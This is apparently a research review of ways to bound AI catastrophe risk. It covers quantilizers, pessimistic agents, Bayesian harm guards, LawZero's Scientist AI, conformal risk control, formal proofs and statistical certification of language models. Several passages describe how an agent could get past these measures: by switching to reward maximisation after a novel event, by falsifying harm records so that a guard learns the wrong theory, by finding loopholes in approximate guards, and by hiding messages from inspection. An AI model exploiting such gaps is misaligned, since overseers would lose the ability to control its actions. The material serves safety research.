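Suppose the people would never sabotage a client's network. An imitator trained on a million of their completed tasks might still put the chance of sabotage in the next task at one in a million, using the formula that gave a one-in-twelve chance of failure after ten successful products. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat could then sabotage up to 9.5% of tasks, even though any sabotage would make its divergence from the real people infinite.

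Unfamiliar situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act, and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the people until some event first happens, then does whatever earns the most reward, so no evidence from before the event counts against it. If this program is 20 bits longer than an accurate description of the people, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to maximising reward, and the switch adds about 14 nats, once, to its KL divergence from the imitator.

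The divergence this requires doesn't depend on how long the agent then runs, so a limit that looks tiny per action can still allow a permanent change in behaviour. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model gave empty replies a neutral score, half the maximum, which was apparently better than risking a negative reply. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and staying silent then used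 almost none. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence less reliably.

In comparisons scored by another model, the original Mixtral beat the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its measured divergence implied. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, so divergence per word would have been a misleading measure. The experiment shows an agent exploiting an imitator's uncertainty, but the resulting silence was harmless, and the evidence comes from only a few training runs of one model that is weak by current standards.

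Cohen and colleagues suggest using a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one plausible model gives sabotaging a network a probability of zero, the agent never does it. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set includes the correct model, any limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people.

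The agent has to ask for help less and less often. But the limit may prevent it from using superhuman strategies that no person would try. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

### Acting on the worst plausible model of the world

An agent can also be cautious about its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers many world models, each a hypothesis about the effects of its actions. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, then follows the plan with the highest score.

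Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, can act in its place. The agent defers to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could get clearly more reward than its own cautious plan would, or when all of its plans have a worst-case reward of zero.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Over the agent's entire lifetime, the probability that it causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

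(1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model, and cw is the probability it initially gives to a false model that matches the true one until E happens, after which all reward stops forever.

Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the agent's relative belief in them. While the false model remains in the agent's set, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The false model can leave the set only if belief in the true model falls to (1 − β) ÷ c or lower. By a standard theorem about fair bets, the chance that this belief ever falls to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. Setting f = (1 − β) ÷ (c × w) gives the bound.

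Suppose w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand. With β at 95%, the formula gives 50 million, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To get a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, the developer must set 1 − β to 10⁻¹³, so the agent has to consider everything except the least likely ten-trillionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, so that the agent learns which model is true. If that raised w to 10%, 1 − β could be as large as 10⁻⁸ for the same risk.

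The theorem holds even if nobody defines the catastrophe or recognises it when it happens. It assumes that the agent's models include the true one and the false copy, that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the mentor never causes the catastrophe. The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause the first engineered pandemic may also avoid the first use of a new vaccine unless its mentor chooses it.

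Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action that earns 1 and another that earns ½, the agent learns to prefer the better action. The theorem doesn't specify how long any of this takes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has already reached, so a self-driving car that has crashed would count as performing well if the mentor could do no better from that point.

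An agent seems to need some help from a mentor to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an early disaster counts against the agent permanently. It assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and has the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Both the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking for help then approach zero, but the guaranteed progress can be very slow. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2). Halving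 the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

### When the base policy may be unsafe

A developer that relies on a base policy still has to find one it can trust, a problem that *Embedded Agency* also raises. Establishing a policy's safety by counting clean tasks is no easier for people than for the agent, since a base risk of one in a billion still takes 3 billion clean tasks to support. A language model trained on internet text is a doubtful choice of base policy, because it has also learned from the writing of criminals. Cohen and colleagues reply that the base policy needs to be trustworthy only about the particular outcomes the developer wants to prevent. This requirement is easier to meet, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean tasks needed.

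Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, reduce the dependence on any single model. Their method uses k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to write that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k.
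4. If the answer fails, try again, and give no answer after R failed rounds.

An answer that only one model would write will usually be rejected, even if nobody can see anything wrong with it. This matters for hidden messages and some planted security flaws, which inspection provably can't detect. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if two of three models each have a risk of one in a billion, s is 2 and R is 10, the bound is one in 100 million, even if the third model is malicious.

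This method makes the system less useful because it leaves some requests unanswered. If a single round succeeds 20% of the time, the system gives no answer to 11% of requests with R = 10, 33% with R = 5 and 80% with R = 1. The success rate depends on how much the models agree, and even harmless models may agree very little. Kalai and colleagues warn that the bound applies to one request at a time and doesn't cover harm from many interactions. Some attacks work on many models at once, which would leave too few safe ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that identifies models unsafe for a given task and excludes them from the decision.

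### Whether developers could build these agents

Quantilizers are fairly easy to approximate when q is not too small. For a q of 1%, the agent can draw 1,000 plans from the base policy and pick one of the best ten at random. If q is one in a million, it would have to draw at least a million plans for each decision, or search for good ones in a way that no longer samples from the base policy.

Pessimistic agents are much harder to build because they have to weigh an enormous range of world models. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful one and hope that approximations will preserve the results. A developer could train a few dozen models and treat their disagreement as a sign of danger, but the theorem would no longer apply if all of them overlooked the same catastrophe. Where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach for their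 pessimistic imitator without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting how strongly an agent optimises will be worth the lost capability. Such a limit weakens all of the agent's planning, whereas a guard that blocks only actions flagged as dangerous doesn't affect the rest. The paper is more positive about shortening the agent's planning horizon. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which agents that learned from an overseer's approval of each step, instead of from later results, avoided reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. That training removes one incentive for harmful plans, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

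## Blocking actions by a cautious estimate of harm

A guard lets the agent plan as well as it can and checks each action just before the agent takes it. A separate program, the estimator, estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guard blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. If the estimates were never too low, no permitted action would carry a risk above the threshold. But the estimator can't learn the probability of a catastrophe by counting past ones. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things we can't tolerate from a superintelligent AI.

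### Competing theories of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound from many theories. Each theory is a hypothesis about how the world produces the data, and each gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. The estimator starts with a prior weight for every theory, multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

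Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can fail if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction of harm is never lower than the correct one, but a large enough committee will include somebody who expects disaster from every action. The guard therefore needs a way to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

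Bounding the harm probability is easiest when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 and eventually stays above every other theory's. From then on, the estimator can pick the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the bound. If the chosen theory isn't the true one, it has less weight but at least as large a product, so its harm probability must be higher. A developer can't tell from the theorem how much data this takes, and so can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

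An agent's observations aren't independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. The true theory may then never dominate, but it is unlikely to lose nearly all its weight. A rival theory gains on it only when something happens that the rival considered more likely. For example, a rival may be certain of an outcome that really has a 1 in 100 chance. If the outcome occurs, the rival gains by a factor of 100, but 99 times out of 100 it doesn't occur and the rival is refuted. The rival's average gain from an observation z is

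Σ P_true(z) × [P_rival(z) ÷ P_true(z)] = Σ P_rival(z) ≤ 1,

so on average it gains nothing. By the theorem about fair bets that also underlies pessimistic agents, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ.

The guard can therefore rank the theories by weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. If α is less than δ × w, where w is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. In that case, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is always an upper bound on that action's true harm probability.

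### A case with three theories

Suppose an agent plans to delete a folder from a hospital's server. It searches the server's settings and finds no program that refers to the folder. The guard evaluates three theories.

| Theory | Prior weight | Chance of finding no reference | Updated weight | Chance that deletion causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 50% | 80% | 83% | 1 in a million |
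| The billing office needs them | 40% | 20% | 16.6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| An emergency system needs them | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 20% |

The weighted average of the harm probabilities is about 0.1%, so a guard that used this average with a 1% threshold would permit the deletion. The rule for independent data uses the emergency theory, which has the highest product of weight and harm probability. This gives an estimate of 20%, so the deletion is blocked.

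For dependent data, whether the guard blocks the deletion depends on α. With α at 0.05, the guard drops the emergency theory, estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000 and permits the deletion. If the emergency theory is true, this α guarantees only a 50% chance that the bound always holds, because 0.05 is half of that theory's prior weight. To guarantee a 99% chance, α has to be below 0.001. The guard then keeps all three theories and blocks the deletion.

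More evidence can make the cautious guard less strict. Suppose a hospital engineer confirms that the files are unused. This confirmation would have a 1% chance of happening under the emergency theory and be nearly certain under the other two, so the emergency theory's weight falls to about 0.004%. The guard then ignores that theory even with α just below 0.001, and lets the agent delete the folder.

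A real guard would have to consider far more theories, so the true one would start with much less weight. If w is one in a million and the developer wants δ to be 1 in 10,000, α has to be below 10⁻¹⁰. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out could then block an action.

### What caution did in an experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each of ten features was either present or absent on a lever, and the lever's average payout was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The 1,024 possible lists served as the theories. If a single payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's search for reward also made harm more likely. Each guard ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

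A guard given the true probabilities almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 10%. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. A guard that averaged over the theories prevented all explosions at low thresholds but also allowed many at higher ones.

With α close to 0, the dependent-data guard blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the guard rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more as the guard became less cautious, but at the 10% threshold its reward eventually fell because explosions cut too many episodes short. At intermediate values of α, the guard did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse. The experiment favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden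 lists from the same distribution that the guards used as their prior.

The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but this overall record was misleading. For actions with a true explosion risk of 50%, guards with a large α usually underestimated the risk. They overestimated it mainly for less dangerous actions.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the true theory is among those the guard considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, calls this requirement circular. A developer could confirm it for an agent with open-ended uses only by showing that the agent's world model is accurate about everything relevant to harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

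A developer could try to avoid the circularity by considering an enormous range of theories, such as every possible computer program. The developer could then be fairly confident that the range included the true theory without knowing which one it was. But w would be tiny, the guard would block nearly everything, and no computer could do the calculation. A narrower range is practical, but there is less reason to think it includes the true theory.

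Bengio and colleagues state the assumption and note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight goes to the theories closest to it. The bound can still fail, because a theory that predicts nearly all the data well can be wrong about a rare disaster. The weights may also never settle. If a coin is fair and the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, nearly all the weight will shift from one theory to the other infinitely often. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. The critique says that mathematicians may be able to close these gaps, and it does not present its objection as a refutation.

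The theories must also assign a probability to harm. Developers need not define harm exactly, since an instruction can have different meanings under different theories, but they need data that carry information about harm. This is a problem if an agent can falsify the data. One theory may predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can separate the two, so with a small enough α both stay in the set. If falsifying records is harmful under the true theory, the guard can block the first attempt. But if an attempt succeeds, later evidence will favour the wrong theory.

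A real guard can only approximate these calculations. If it samples theories in proportion to their weight, it needs about ten billion samples on average to find one with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, and that could be the one that predicts a catastrophe. A neural network that imitates the exact guard will also make mistakes, which an agent may find by searching for profitable actions the guard permits. Searching for loopholes in an exact guard would gain the agent nothing, because the theorem covers every possible action at once.

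### An estimator without goals

An estimator that can foresee catastrophes could be dangerous if it had its own goals, because it could give low estimates of harm for actions that served them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI to avoid this problem. LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, is developing it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, compares the Predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands.

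The training data would separate facts from claims. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would enter as facts. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the data would record as fact only that she wrote it, and the Predictor would have to use this and other evidence to estimate how likely the bridge is to be safe. Users could then ask for that estimate, instead of what a person would probably say about the bridge.

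Training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for influencing outcomes this way, though it can still forecast the effects of its answers when asked.

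The guard uses the same Predictor to estimate the probability of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guard in place. They group possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in a band, then

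probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

With R at one in a billion and C at 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many false safety judgments that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on those expectations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. A search could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but R might not be small even if the search found none.

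The argument doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken answer, honest errors due to missing data, or deliberate misuse. It also measures safety against the best prediction from the available data, not against the truth. It therefore doesn't have to assume that the true theory is among those considered, but the system may overlook a hazard that the data don't reveal. The guard is also less cautious than the 2024 version because it uses an average over theories (0.1% in the hospital case) instead of the worst plausible one.

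The Predictor might also fail to express something it has learned. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that such a system may do this but won't lie. A guard that fails to express a danger it has learned about could still let a harmful action through.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This applies to how honestly the Predictor answers, but a guard that withholds answers still makes the system less useful. The paper also lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but does not give a completed algorithm for it.

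Another objection in the online critique is that no theorem about training can stop people from building goal-seeking software around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues respond to a similar concern by requiring such software to make its choices by explicit, audited criteria, but people have to enforce that requirement. Their argument doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes that developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and worry that it will come too late.

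### Setting the threshold from examples

Conformal risk control does not require theories of the world. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with any scoring method, even a crude one, and uses labelled examples to choose a threshold. *CORA* (2026) uses this method to guard agents that operate mobile apps.

The developer collects n proposed actions, scores each one for risk and finds out whether it would be harmful. Let k be the number of harmful actions that a given threshold would permit. The guard uses the highest threshold for which

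(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ L,

where L is the limit on the average rate of permitted harm. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through nine harmful actions. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful and gets through. The proof assumes that the actions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n examples and the next action is equally likely.

If the limit is one in a million, n + 1 must be at least a million, even for a threshold that permits no harmful examples. With fewer examples, no threshold qualifies and the guard must block everything. A developer with a billion actions a day and a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ examples, which is equivalent to 10,000 years of its agent's actions.

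The zero-failure formula requires three times as much data because it gives 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee is an average over the next action and the possible sets of examples (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so the threshold from any one set may be too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images with a limit of 10% on the share of diseased pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation between splits came from the limited number of test images.

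*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes versions that meet the limit with a chosen level of confidence. One uses a general inequality that requires very many examples when the limit is small. At 95% confidence and with no failures, it needs about 18,000 permitted examples to support a limit of 1%, and about 1.8 trillion to support a limit of one in a million.

When harm is so rare that none of a million examples is harmful, every threshold satisfies the formula and the guard permits everything. The average guarantee still holds, but only because the agent was already safe enough without a guard. Adding invented catastrophes to the examples would give the guard something to block, but catastrophes would then be far more common in the examples than in real use, so the examples would no longer be exchangeable with the agent's next action.

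*CORA* says a 1% limit ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but its formula limits permitted harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guard permits 100, ten of which are harmful, the guard has met the limit even though 10% of the actions the agent took were harmful.

A system can also meet an overall limit even though its failures are concentrated in one kind of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) divides an agent's calls to other software into fields, such as a payment's recipient, and gives each type of field its own threshold and limit. This requires enough examples of each type, so the method pools types that it can't certify separately.

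Changing the agent changes the actions it proposes, which makes old examples less relevant. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes its examples from a policy known to be safe and reweights them by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the safe one to take each action. It then limits that ratio to keep the estimated risk within the user's tolerance, much as a quantilizer limits how far it departs from its base policy.

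The standard guarantee also requires that blocking more actions never increases the loss. This condition fails if the guard stops an agent after it has disconnected a hospital's old server but before it has connected the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases if changing one example doesn't shift the chosen threshold too much.

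### What a lower threshold blocks

Unless the estimator separates harmful from harmless actions perfectly, lowering the threshold blocks more of both. In the table below, harmless actions have scores that follow a bell curve, and harmful actions have scores that follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | Harmful actions permitted | Harmless actions blocked |
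|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.13% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.003% | 84% |

The guard is much more likely to interrupt long tasks. If a harmless task takes a thousand actions and the guard's errors are independent, even the loosest threshold in the table lets only 26% of such tasks finish without an interruption. The next loosest lets about one in ten billion finish. Real errors would probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer tasks would be interrupted. A better estimator would reduce both kinds of error. If it separated the two groups by six standard deviations instead of three, a threshold halfway between them would permit 0.13% of harmful actions and block 0.13% of harmless ones.

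The developer must also add up the risks of all the actions it permits. With the worst-plausible-theory guard, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most δ plus the sum of the thresholds for the permitted actions. If the developer gives half of its 1 in 10,000 limit to δ and divides the rest equally among 365 billion actions, each threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The guard would then block the hospital deletion even if the theory that nobody needs the files were certain to be true, because that theory still gives a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

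Scientist AI's guard measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, where the odds are the chance that harm occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the probability of harm is small, a threshold of 0.01 lets an answer raise it by about 1% of its existing value. That adds one in 100 million if the background risk is one in a million, but 1 in 10,000 if the background risk is 1%. About 70 answers just under this threshold could together double the odds of harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want a limit on the system's total risk, which the developer could divide into fixed thresholds or manage as a running budget. Under a running budget, the guard adds up the estimated risk of what it has permitted and blocks any action that would take the total over the limit. This allows a few riskier but valuable actions when most actions carry almost no risk, but customers early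 in the year could use up the budget.

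## Proving that a bound holds

A running budget of estimated risk protects the public only if the estimates are right. A proof replaces some of those estimates with deduction, so anyone who accepts its assumptions and verifies its steps has to accept its conclusion. A proof about a small program can rule out failures too rare to appear in billions of tests, but for an agent that acts in the world, most of the difficulty is in getting the assumptions right.

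### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. One of the paper's examples is making DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the AI has to verify that a sequence's risk is below a conservative limit.

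A guarantee can limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out. For example, a specification can state that "the chance of making a dangerous sequence within a year is below 1 in 10,000", and a verifier can prove that statement relative to the world model. The world model can also be a distribution over competing theories, like the one used in the Bayesian harm bound. People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

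They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and a simple form of automated attack is at level 4. A level 9 verifier produces a bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to follow. They argue that level 9 is enough when the proof is formal, because a computer can check a proof that nobody could read. People then only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

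A proof carries over to reality only as far as the world model does. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The developer's agent takes a billion actions a day, so an ε of one in a billion would allow about one failure a day even with a flawless proof. To meet the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is also the limit on the agent's own risk per action. The developer would therefore still have to show that a probability is this small, but for an error in the world model instead of a failure by the agent.

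### Intervals through a small network

The narrowest proofs concern only a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose a small network scores an action for risk from two measurements, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and raises an alarm if its output reaches 0.5. An assessor wants to prove that errors of up to 0.1 in each measurement can't cause a false alarm. The network has one layer of two neurons, which replace negative values with zero:

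h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), output = h₁ − h₂.

Interval bound propagation carries a range, instead of a single number, through each step. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Output | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 |

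The true output always lies within the final range, but the range is too wide to prove that the network won't raise a false alarm. Its upper end combines the highest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.4. Both neurons stay positive for these inputs, so the output is x₁ − 2x₂, which never exceeds 0.4, and the network is in fact safe from false alarms.

This slack tends to accumulate from layer to layer, so the range for a large network may include almost any output. Exact methods avoid it by analyzing each neuron's on and off cases separately, but 100 neurons that could be either on or off can produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Developers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this usually makes it less accurate.

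### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks because it uses only their outputs. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The formula comes from the worst case. Whatever the network, moving the input by a distance r can lower the answer's probability at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R.

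The assessor can't calculate p exactly, so has to use a lower bound estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If 1,000 out of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p at 99% confidence is 99.54%, and R is 2.6σ. A million out of a million raises R only to 4.4σ.

The certified changes are also small. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and a σ of 0.25, the larger radius is about 1.1. An attacker who spread that change evenly could shift each value by only 0.3% of the full range.

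*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version for text to certify that a detector will still recognise a harmful prompt after an attacker changes a limited number of tokens or adds a suffix. Each configuration covered 50 prompts with a million samples per prompt, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 certificates hold could be as low as 61%.

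A guarantee that covers only small edits to a request may not stop someone who wants a harmful answer, because they can rewrite the whole request. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) make this point in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, where they say that proofs for a small neighbourhood around an input don't naturally apply to attacks through prompts.

### Shields

A shield is a simple program that lets a learning agent choose only among actions already proved safe in its current situation, so the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's network.

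Suppose an agent controls the pump of a 100-litre water tank. Customers draw 2 to 6 litres a minute, and the pump adds 8 litres a minute when it is on. The level therefore rises by 2 to 6 litres a minute with the pump on and falls by 2 to 6 with it off. Each minute, the shield forces the pump on if the level is below 6 litres, forces it off if the level is above 94, and otherwise leaves the choice to the agent. Every permitted action keeps the level between 0 and 100 litres, and at least one action is permitted at every level in that range. By induction, the tank never runs dry or overflows, whatever policy the agent has learned.

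A shield often has to look further ahead. If the pump took five minutes to respond, the shield would have to switch it on at any level below 36 litres.

The shield restricts the agent only near the limits, and the agent can be a network of any size. But engineers must be able to describe every possible situation and the effect of each action in it. They can do this for a pump, but not for an agent that writes code and uses the internet. Even for the pump, the proof covers only dangers in the world model. If the model leaves out burst pipes, a burst that drains 20 litres a minute will empty the tank even though the shield works as designed.

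Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want systems to check, while running, whether observations still fit the world model. If the observations no longer fit, a trustworthy backup should take over, because switching off a controller can also be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

### Certifying language models

For language models, "certification" usually means a statistical bound. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that methods which analyse a network's internals don't scale to these models, lose too much precision, and need parameters that companies keep private. They instead treat the model as a black box, sample prompts independently from a stated distribution, and calculate a confidence interval for the share of acceptable replies. They consider this the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed models.

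*Lumos* uses the same kind of arithmetic as counting clean test runs, but adds a programming language for writing down the distribution, so that other people can inspect it, change it and repeat the test. A tester represents possible scenes or questions as points in a graph and links the related ones. The program then draws random pieces of the graph and turns them into prompts. In driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, the test showed with high confidence that the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10% of the time.

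Wang and colleagues certified bounds on the probability of a catastrophic reply over a whole conversation. They linked similar questions in a graph and drew random sequences of questions from it. In one variant, the sequence moved towards a harmful goal when the model answered and away from it when the model refused. A judging model then checked whether any reply revealed the dangerous information. Among the models from 2025 that they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were the safest. For the worst model, the certified lower bound was as high as 70%.

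That figure applies to hostile questions, not to ordinary use. Certifying safety would be much harder, since even on the researchers' own distribution, proving a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a failure.

A certificate, like a test record, covers only the system and use it was made for. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), changing the model, its instructions, its sampling settings or the prompt distribution requires a new calculation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models with the help of imperfect AI judges, warns against relying too heavily on statistical certificates when the stakes are high.

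For a single prompt, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds that hold with certainty, unlike bounds from sampling. It uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token. The program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and applies a fixed test to each finished reply. Suppose replies with a total probability of 70% have passed the test, replies with 5% have failed, and the other 25% are unresolved. The chance of a failing reply is then between 5% and 30%, and the range narrows as the program continues.

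The program may need to examine only a few likely replies to prove that a prompt is risky, but an astronomical number to prove that it is safe. If replies are 100 tokens long and the model always chooses between one token with a probability of 90% and another with 10%, the program would have to examine about 8 trillion replies to account for half of the total probability. To prove a bound of one in a million, it would have to account for all but a millionth.

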